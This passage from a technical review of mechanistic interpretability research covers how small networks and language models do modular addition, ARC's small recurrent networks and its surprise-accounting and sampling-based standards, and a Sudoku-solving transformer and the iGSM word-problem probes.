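Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that they didn't all seem to use the same method. They called the algorithm from the earlier study the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but instead of adding angles it takes the point halfway between a and b, which lies inside the circle:

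midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. In the modulo 7 example, 4+4, 3+5 and 2+6 all give 1, and their midpoints lie on one line at distances of 1, 0.62 and 0.22 from the centre. The network only has to identify the line. For this it needs absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that set negative numbers to zero, whereas the Clock has to multiply a's coordinates by b's. But the closer a midpoint is to the centre, the harder it is to tell which line it is on, so the score depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

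Clock: score(c) = cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed, so that it always mixed the two inputs in the same proportions. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. This network got only 33% of sums right with one circle but 91% with three, because pairs that fall near the centre of one circle are usually further out on another. The standard network behaved more like a Clock and got every sum right with three circles. Changing the attention strength or network width could switch a network abruptly between the two algorithms, and some networks used neither.

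If tiny networks trained on the same sums learn different algorithms, an explanation of one small model might reveal little about the next. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the algorithms differ. They downloaded two of Zhong's trained networks, one classed as a Clock and one as a Pizza, and looked at the neurons' inputs before the nonlinear function. In both networks, the neurons of a given frequency formed the flat disc produced by adding two points on a circle, as in the Pizza algorithm. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. McCracken and others had already argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that all these networks share a more abstract method, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers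 until only one is left.

The two accounts disagree mostly about the second step, which was already the least certain. Both include circular embeddings and a final sum of cosines, but they differ on how the network gets from one to the other. So an explanation can pass demanding ablation tests and still not rule out a different mechanism for the middle step, if the tests mostly cover that step's inputs and outputs.

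According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier studies found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. The 2026 study trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113 and found a simple pattern after reordering the numbers as successive powers of a single number. The network turns multiplication into addition by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting from the zeroth, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, which are the second and third powers, one can add the exponents and look up the fifth power, which is 5. The weights had looked complicated only because researchers had analysed them using waves over the numbers in their usual order.

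### Cores shared by separately trained networks

Researchers found both algorithms by looking for circles and waves. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tries to recover mechanisms without guessing their form, and to keep only what separately trained networks share. In the paper, an algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a model's activations that a task depends on.

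The method has three stages. The first records the activations in one layer for many inputs and calculates how strongly a small change in each activation would affect the output. Combining the two gives the core, the directions that both vary a lot and matter to the output. The second stage uses ablation to test whether the core is sufficient and necessary. In the third, Schiffman examines the activations within the core, often by fitting a linear rule for how they change from one step to the next. The rule's eigenvalues, numbers that describe how it stretches, shrinks or rotates the space, don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so they can be used to compare networks whose individual weights have nothing in common.

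Schiffman applied the method in four settings, starting with three one-layer transformers that learned to predict a random process with four states. Their weights were almost unrelated, but each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations. The cores were nearly perpendicular to one another, yet after a change of coordinates they correlated at about 0.99. The cores' eigenvalues also closely matched those of the process.

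Three two-layer transformers learned addition modulo 53. Their cores formed when the networks grokked, and the rule for adding 1 was a set of rotations. The method found this circular structure without assuming it, although choosing "add 1" as the step to examine required knowing the task. The networks did the same type of computation but used different frequencies.

With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. The networks could still do the task with as few dimensions as before, but an experimenter had to remove many more to stop them. Schiffman's explanation is that weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, which favours spreading the work over many rotations. One rotation of strength 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while ten rotations of strength 0.1 incur a total penalty of only 0.1. Turning weight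 decay off after grokking kept the cores small. The growth may depend on the set-up, since the network that learned addition modulo 113 still relied on five frequencies after 40,000 passes with weight decay.

If removing facts from a minimal reasoning model frees up space, training may fill that space with extra copies of a computation the model already performs, and ablation easily misses a mechanism that has copies.

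The other two settings used six language models, ranging from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. In each model, Schiffman found a single direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. The score was how often the model favoured plural verbs more after a plural subject than after a singular one, with chance at 50%. It was at least 91% when only this direction was kept, at most 25% when it was removed, and at most 10% when it was reversed. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction cut the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised that of "are" from 6% to 75%. Positions along this direction correlated across model families at 0.62 to 0.94. For working out which of two people a sentence refers to, Schiffman had to remove two linked cores at different points in the text, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total,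 to bring performance close to chance.

These results support the premise that small models resemble large ones, at least for grammar. But a core explains much less than the account of addition modulo 113 does. A direction for "plural" shows where the information is and what changing it does, but not how the weights compute that the subject is plural. Schiffman also acknowledges that a researcher must start with a precise question about one behaviour, so the method can't list everything a model does.

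### Whether language models add in the same way

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, which gives no special role to remainders after division by 113. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock algorithm in three of them, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers below 100. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively. All three represent a number by its position along a straight line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix. These periods suit decimal notation because the circle that repeats every 10 numbers gives the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 shows whether a number is even.

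To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with a helix fitted to a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.2, while inserting the real activations for that number raised it by 8.3. They found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts, and replacing their inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly three quarters of that performance. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, including division and multiplying by 1.5.

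In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied two of the same models and two sizes of Llama 3, and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They describe a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of suitable answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the result is between 150 and 180. Others respond to an even number or to a particular range of inputs. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they raise the score of 158 the most.

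Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. On sums that fit a pattern, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points when the researchers disabled all the neurons for that pattern. It fell by less on other sums. When the model made mistakes, it had enough relevant neurons, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. The researchers chose the patterns themselves, and they admit that people tend to look for patterns they already recognise.

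The two descriptions are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 might be responding to the peak of a much longer wave. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such waves exist but think they are only part of the mechanism. The more important disagreement is whether the model first computes the sum and then reads out the answer, or whether separate rules promote the answer directly. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which proposes its own layer-by-layer account of how Llama 3 8B adds, lists further evidence on both sides, including separate groups of neurons for each decimal digit. Anthropic's researchers have also traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

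Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, offer the best evidence so far that there is an intermediate sum. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not add modulo 12 like the small networks, although it represents months on a circle, which would make that method natural. When they copied the relevant activations from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Even when the model got a month question wrong, this procedure recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so the conversion caused many of the errors.

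The addition takes place largely in 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's total. These neurons fall into groups for different periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, and the model uses them for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answers by adjusting these waves, but only after making them ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the model contribute too.

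Studying the small network therefore showed researchers what kind of feature to look for, but Llama 3.1 8B doesn't use the small network's algorithm for calendar questions. It can't even do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. A researcher who had found the circle of months and stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the two models use the same algorithm, and a successful probe can mislead in a similar way.

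The same few neurons do the addition whatever the question is about, which is the most encouraging detail for the proposal. The model uses the fact that August is the eighth month before the addition, and the fact that the fourteenth month is February again after it. Reasoning and knowledge are in largely separate parts of this ordinary model. Goedecke's doubt remains, though, because the model may have needed its wider knowledge to learn to add this way.

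## Finding the second-largest number: networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical ways to predict how AI systems will behave, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, far fewer than the networks that learned modular addition. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters, but couldn't fully explain it.

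The three networks, which have 10, 32 and 432 parameters, find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Given 3, 1, 5, 2, the answer is the first position, because 3 is the second-largest number. The task requires no facts about the world.

### The network

A recurrent network reads its input one number at a time. It carries a short list of activations, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. For inputs x_0 to x_{n−1}, ARC's networks compute:

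h_0 = 0

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)

scores = W_oh h_n

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If the hidden state has d neurons, W_hi has d weights, which bring in the new number, and W_hh has d² weights, which carry over the previous state. W_oh has nd weights, which convert the final state into a score for each of the n positions, so the network has d + d² + nd weights in total. Its answer is the position with the highest score.

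| Neurons (d) | Inputs (n) | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

ARC's hand-built version of the smallest network has these weights:

W_hi = (1, −1)

W_hh = first row (−1, 1), second row (1, −1)

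W_oh = first row (1, −1), second row (−1, 1)

With only two inputs, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. The network handles the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) as follows:

| | Input (1, 2) | Input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| State after the first number | ReLU(1, −1) = (1, 0) | ReLU(2, −2) = (2, 0) |
| State after the second number | ReLU(−1+2, 1−2) = (1, 0) | ReLU(−2+1, 2−1) = (0, 1) |
| Scores | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
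| Answer | first position | second position |

For any two inputs, the scores are x_1 − x_0 and x_0 − x_1, so the smaller number always gets the higher score. The second neuron is there partly to handle negative inputs. If x_0 is −3, the first neuron becomes zero and loses the value, but the second neuron stores it as 3.

### Estimates deduced from the weights

ARC uses a version of the strictest of the four standards for explanations. Its term for an accuracy figure deduced from the weights is "mechanistic estimate". Such an estimate can be very crude. For example, before any analysis, one could guess that a network choosing among ten positions will be right 10% of the time.

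One way to judge an estimate is to compare its squared error with the computation it took. The alternative is random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. Sampling is hard to beat on small networks. The 432-parameter network needs fewer than 3,000 multiplications per input, so a laptop can run 10,000 samples, or under 30 million multiplications, in a fraction of a second. That many samples typically give the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

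ARC's other test, surprise accounting, asks how surprising the network's performance still is once one has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of one coin toss. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads, or 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR gate takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107 bits.

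A better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two must always be TRUE. Checking this takes 1 bit for the last gate, 15 for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pattern of AND and OR gates. This leaves no surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. By this measure, a lookup table explains memorised facts well enough if no other explanation has lower total surprise.

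### Ten parameters

The trained 10-parameter network works much like the hand-built one, but its weights are less tidy. Rescaling its neurons can make the weights in W_hi exactly 1 and −1 without changing its answers. The other weights then have the same signs as in the hand-built version.

Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first position's. It should be negative when x_1 is larger than x_0 and positive when x_1 is smaller. Since the network only computes weighted sums and applies ReLU, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and within each wedge

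Δ = a_0 x_0 − a_1 x_1

where a_0 and a_1 are positive. In four of the wedges, only one neuron is active at the end, and ARC can show that Δ has the right sign just by checking which of a_0 and a_1 is larger. In the other two, which lie along the line x_0 = x_1, both neurons are active. Here the network is right about every input only if a_0 and a_1 are equal.

Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The boundary between the network's two answers is therefore slightly tilted away from the line x_0 = x_1, and the network gets the inputs in the gap wrong. The test inputs are Gaussian, so they are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the error rate is the gap's share of a full circle:

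1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This estimate is very close to the error rate ARC measured. It took a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for similar precision.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a_0 and a_1 is larger in each of the four simpler wedges
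- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation used in training, which probably had to make those coefficients almost equal, so ARC is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding. The claim rests on judgement, because ARC has not directly measured how much optimisation training applied. One could also argue for a total of 36, because when only one neuron is active, the ratio of a_0 to a_1 is the size of one of the weights in W_hh, which ARC has already compared with 1.

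This analysis checks the wedges one by one, which would be infeasible for a network with many more steps. Sixteen neurons over ten steps have 160 on-or-off states, giving up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, although most can never occur. A case-by-case explanation would soon contain more bits of surprise than the total number of bits in the weights.

### Thirty-two parameters, then 432

For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and found it could roughly match sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is for the 10-parameter network.

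The 432-parameter network has too many cases even for that, so ARC looked for features in the hidden state. It started with neurons 2 and 4, which depend very little on the other neurons. Their weights are close to 1, −1 or 0, and rounding them gives:

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

On the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2, they behave like this:

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
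|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum up to the previous input, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it.

Neurons 6 and 7 build on these two. Neuron 7 computes the running maximum minus the latest input, which is 5 − 2 = 3 at the end of the example. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the previous input, the 5, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. Neuron 1 uses all four to leave out the input before that one. ARC calls such features leave-one-out maxima. They are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

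ARC's hand-built network uses 22 neurons to compute all ten leave-one-out maxima, and gets 99% of sequences right. ARC can explain little more of the trained network, for three reasons. Most of the other 11 neurons are more densely connected, so ARC can't isolate them in the same way. Most of the trained neurons also have no known counterpart in the hand-built network. And the rounded weights are only approximations, whose errors matter more for more complex neurons. ARC therefore has a partial description of the trained network, but no good estimate of its accuracy.

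### What readers found

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does for the same amount of computation. A method has to work on average over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights, so that it can't succeed through a lucky guess.

Several readers tried to interpret the network. Martin Keane found that it got every sequence right when he set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, so the smaller numbers must cause its mistakes. Ablating almost any part of the network greatly reduced its accuracy. In his account, the hidden state follows a spiral over time, and its position on the spiral indicates where the second-largest number was. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after it. Another reader closely approximated four of the neurons using the largest number so far, the second-largest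 so far and the time since the largest appeared.

These descriptions came largely from watching the network run. Someone replied to ask Keane whether he could deduce the same patterns from the weights, as an estimate would require. He then worked out which neurons are active at each step, so the later steps could be combined into a single matrix. But the matrix is different for every pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, and ten positions give 90 such pairs, which makes the description long for a network with 432 weights. ARC has not announced a solution to the challenge.

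### Proofs instead of estimates

A stricter approach is to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models, which averaged 99.9% accuracy, and wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this mechanism to different degrees.

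| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the attention and copying steps separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation, with fewer cases | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof covers at most three different numbers at a time, so it takes about four million times less computation than the first. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. But a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out, including the possibility that small, apparently patternless irregularities in the weights all push the model towards the wrong answer. These allowances add up, so the guarantee becomes weak even when the irregularities do little harm in practice. Gross and colleagues consider these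 "structureless errors" a key obstacle.

ARC thinks that proofs about large networks are unrealistic for this reason. Mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is still the sensible guess. ARC likewise makes estimates by assuming that parts of a network are unrelated, and can revise them if someone points out a connection. For the model that finds the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

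### Matching random sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) generalizes the comparison with sampling into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has a short explanation that an algorithm could use to deduce the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling could with similar computation. An explanation is short if its length is at most a constant factor times that of the list of weights.

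An early version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could be just the average output. ARC now requires that one explanation can be used to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The practical purpose is to predict rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

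Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, confirmed part of the principle for networks with random, untrained weights. Their method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and uses the weights to approximate those of each layer in turn, without running any inputs through the network. With 256 neurons per layer and the same amount of computation, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less in networks with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

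The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

However, Wu and colleagues don't know whether such methods can match sampling on very deep, narrow or trained networks. The 432-parameter network is narrow and trained, and it applies the same weights ten times in a row. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because reusing weights allows more structure to arise by chance.

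ARC hopes to extend its methods from random networks to trained ones by following training and recording each new piece of structure as it forms. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher, speaking for himself, says that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of learned structure, and that continued failure on simple cases "will be a huge red flag". AIcrowd, which runs a public contest with ARC to improve the methods for random networks, describes doing the same for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

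### Whether the standard is too strict

ARC's comparison with sampling is reasonable if the goal is to predict rare failures, because a partial description of a network might miss the part that causes them. The summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide the formal definition that mechanistic interpretability has lacked. But ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet fully formal.

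The standard seems both too strict and too lenient for judging whether people can understand a network. The account of neurons 2 and 4 is clear, follows from the weights, and could be used to predict how they will respond to a new sequence. It is just as informative about those two neurons without an accuracy figure, and a pragmatic researcher might well stop there. An estimate could also match sampling without helping anyone understand the network. ARC accepts that its explanations may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the networks themselves. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

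Even by more ordinary standards, the 432-parameter network is only partly explained. ARC has a clear account of five of its 16 neurons, and the readers' descriptions are incomplete. This counts against the proposal, because the network has no world knowledge to make it harder to explain. A minimal reasoning model with Karpathy's billion parameters would have more than two million times as many weights, and its neurons could be just as densely connected even with its facts removed.

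Making a network smaller may make it harder to explain. ARC's hand-built network is more accurate than the trained one and easier to follow, but it needs 22 neurons and 726 weights. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't use the same layout, and some of its neurons probably serve several purposes. The modular addition network had over 500 times as many weights as the 16-neuron network, yet Nanda and colleagues explained far more of what it does.

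The task may account for some of this difference, since modular addition has an unusually neat solution. Training may matter too, because weight decay seems to have led the addition networks to their algorithm, and ARC used only a small amount of it. If more weight decay or a few more neurons made the solution in ARC's network easier to understand, that would suggest changing how minimal reasoning models are trained as well as what they know.

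## Sudoku, name tracking and invented arithmetic: small transformers trained to reason

ARC's networks only have to find one number in a short list, while a minimal reasoning model would have to carry out many steps, choosing each one based on those before it. Several groups have trained transformers from scratch on multi-step tasks that need almost no facts about the world, so the resulting models come close to what the proposal describes.

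### How a Sudoku model represents the board

A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid divided into nine three-by-three boxes. Some cells start with digits, and the player fills in the rest so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer to solve these puzzles. Judging by the sizes of its matrices, it has roughly 43 million weights.

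The model learned from step-by-step records of an ordinary program solving 2.7 million puzzles. Its vocabulary has a token for every combination of a cell and a digit, 729 in all, so a single token can mean "row 3, column 5 is 9". Each record lists the clues, then a marker, then the program's moves. The program chooses its moves as follows:

1. It fills in every naked single, which is an empty cell with only one possible digit because the other eight already appear in its row, column or box.
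2. If there are none, it looks for hidden singles. A hidden single is a digit that can go in only one cell of some row, column or box, even if other digits could also go in that cell.
3. If there are none of those either, it picks a cell with as few possible digits as any other, guesses one of them, and goes back if the guess leads to a contradiction.

When several moves are equally good, the program picks one at random so that the model doesn't learn a fixed order. The model completely solved 97.5% of 150,000 unseen puzzles. Some small recursive networks also solve Sudoku, but this transformer writes its moves one at a time, which makes it easier to study how it chooses each one.

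Kniazev and Fijalkow first probed the residual stream at the marker after the clues, when the model has read the puzzle but hasn't yet made a move. Probes for the digits that could still go in each empty cell were perfect in layers 4 to 6, but probes for the digit in each cell never got above about 80% accuracy. Kniazev and Fijalkow had expected the model to represent the board cell by cell, as earlier researchers had found in a transformer trained on the board game Othello.

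The successful probes also gave a hint about how the model stores this information. Each probe corresponds to a direction among the activations, and one can measure how similar two directions are on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For a given digit, the directions for two cells with a row, column or box in common had a similarity of about 0.33. If the cells shared a box and also a row or column, it was about 0.65, and if they shared nothing, it was close to zero. These are almost exactly the values one would get if each cell's direction were the sum of three unrelated directions of equal length, one for its row, one for its column and one for its box:

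similarity = number of directions in common ÷ 3

They therefore trained 243 new probes, one for each digit in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, to detect whether the digit was already there. These were perfect from layer 4 to the last layer. This explains both earlier results. A digit can go in an empty cell if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, so a probe only has to add up three pieces of information. But even if all three contain a 7, those 7s may be in other cells, so the same information doesn't reveal what the cell itself contains. The model may store the cell's contents in another form, or look them up when necessary, since its attention heads can still read the clue tokens.

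To check that the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards on which the model was about to put a certain digit in a certain cell. They changed the activations along only three directions, to indicate that the digit was already in that cell's row, column and box. The original move's score averaged 16.8 before the change and fell by about 25 when they made the change at layer 4. The model's first choice changed in about 99% of cases, and roughly three quarters of the new choices were legal moves on the real board. So the model behaved much as if it had already made the original move and was choosing another.

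This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, but part of the effect may have another cause. Making the same change in the first layer lowered the score by 14, although the probes found no stable representation of rows, columns and boxes before layer 4. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they tried only one kind of intervention on these directions.

### From possible digits to a move

Attention heads in the middle layers apply the rules of Sudoku to particular regions. Many of them attend mostly to a single box, or to three neighbouring rows or columns. They lower the scores of digits already present in a row, column or box and raise the scores of missing ones. Ablating a head removed this effect only in its own region:

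| Region the head covers | Change in the scores of illegal moves there | Change in a similar region elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

In the residual stream just before the last MLP, the right digit already had the highest of the nine scores for its cell in 98.8% of a sample of more than a million naked singles. The model still has to select which cell to fill.

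Of the 3,456 neurons in the last MLP, 91 make this decision for naked singles. Each is active when one particular cell has exactly one possible digit left, and inactive otherwise. Of the board's 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and the other ten have two. An active neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by almost the same amount and barely affects other cells.

Adding the same amount to every digit's score in a cell raises the wrong digits too, but it doesn't change the order of the digits within the cell. Suppose 7 is the only possible digit for one cell and has a score of 8, while the next-highest digit in that cell has a score of 2. In another cell, two digits are still possible, and each has a score of 8. The model gives each of the three leading moves about a third of the probability. If a neuron adds 10 to every digit's score in the first cell, 7 has a score of 18,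 the next-highest digit has 12, and the two digits in the other cell still have 8, so the probability of the 7 rises above 99%.

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested these neurons on 1,000 boards that each had two naked singles. They ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The score of the right digit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score for the other naked single rose by 0.7. The neurons therefore affect the choice of move, and each affects mainly its own cell.

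*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* presents this as an end-to-end account of how a transformer solves a reasoning problem. The account is nearly complete for naked singles, but it doesn't trace how the model finds hidden singles, chooses a guess or recognises that a guess has failed. Naked singles are the most common forced moves, but also the simplest, since finding one only requires checking a single cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow also don't fully explain how the heads select the tokens they attend to. They show by ablation that several parts are necessary, but they didn't test the model with everything else ablated, so it is unclear how many puzzles it could solve using only the mechanisms they describe.

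Even so, they explained more of this model's behaviour than ARC could explain of a network with about 100,000 times fewer weights. Researchers can use Sudoku's explicit rules to work out what to look for. The model's last MLP also has more than 40 neurons for every cell on the board, so it can give each cell its own neuron. A model that had to be as small as possible might need to use the same neuron for several cells.

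### Arithmetic problems that a model can't memorise

Sudoku's rules are the same in every puzzle, but in a word problem the model has to work out from the text how the quantities depend on one another before it can calculate anything. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can learn to do this or only memorises solutions. Nobody knows exactly which problems an existing model saw in training, so they trained a slightly modified version of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch, using only problems they had generated.

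Their generator, iGSM, creates a problem in four steps:

1. It picks a set of categories, such as schools, classrooms, backpacks and stationery, and a few items from each.
2. It decides which items can contain which others. If film studios can contain messenger backpacks, then the number of messenger backpacks in each film studio becomes one of the problem's quantities.
3. For each of these quantities, it randomly chooses up to four things to calculate it from, such as other quantities or a random number. It never lets a quantity depend on itself.
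4. It writes one sentence for each quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question.

In one of the easier problems, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of these two numbers. The number of school daypacks in each film studio is 12 more than the sum of the number of messenger backpacks in it and the number of film studios at Central High. The question is how many backpacks Central High has. Two other sentences, about Riverview High, are irrelevant.

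All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so that large numbers don't cause mistakes. The solution is:

- film studios at Central High: 17 + 13 = 30, which becomes 7
- school daypacks in each film studio: 12 + 13 + 7 = 32, which becomes 9
- backpacks of both kinds in each film studio: 9 + 13 = 22
- backpacks at Central High: 7 × 22 = 154, which becomes 16

To get the third line, the model must know that daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks, which the problem doesn't state. It has to learn the category of each of about 1,600 items from many problems. Ye and colleagues call this world knowledge. So even a model trained on invented problems stores some facts, though far fewer than an ordinary language model.

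A solution's template is the order and types of its steps, without the numbers and names. Problems with 15 operations have an estimated minimum of 7 billion templates, and those with 21 have an estimated minimum of 90 trillion, too many for a model with about 100 million weights to store. The estimates come from sampling: if M random problems all have different templates, the total number of templates is probably at least of the order of M². A fixed rule assigned each template to either training or testing, so the model never saw a test problem's template during training. It therefore couldn't have solved the test problems by memorising whole solutions, but it could have learned smaller tricks that work for many templates.

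In a shorter version of the work, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that the models could solve problems with more operations than any they were trained on, but became less accurate as the number of operations grew. A model trained on problems with up to 21 operations solved 99.4% of new problems with 21 operations, 94.4% with 28 and 82.8% with 32. Another, trained on up to 15 operations, solved 99.1% with 15, 91.8% with 20 and 76.8% with 23. A solution counted only if every step was right. The test problems were about as long in words as the training problems, so the models had to follow longer chains of reasoning without also having to handle longer texts.

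The models also hardly ever calculated anything unnecessary. The solutions in their training data contain only the steps needed for the answer, so a model has to leave out quantities like those about Riverview High to imitate them. It must therefore somehow determine which quantities are needed, though the training solutions never show that planning.

### What the probes found

Ye and colleagues used probes to look for this planning. Before the model wrote anything, they tested whether its activations showed which quantities were needed for the answer and, for each quantity, which others it depended on, directly or indirectly. At each later step, they tested whether the activations showed which quantities the model had already calculated, what their values were, which quantities it could calculate next, and which of those were needed.

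The probes had to work for any quantity in a problem, whereas an ordinary probe answers one fixed question. The researchers therefore cut off the text at the point they wanted to study and appended the name of a quantity, or two names when testing for dependence. They then trained a small change to the embeddings and a linear classifier on the last layer's activations, keeping the other weights fixed. As a control, they trained the same kind of probes on a transformer with random weights, and these did much worse.

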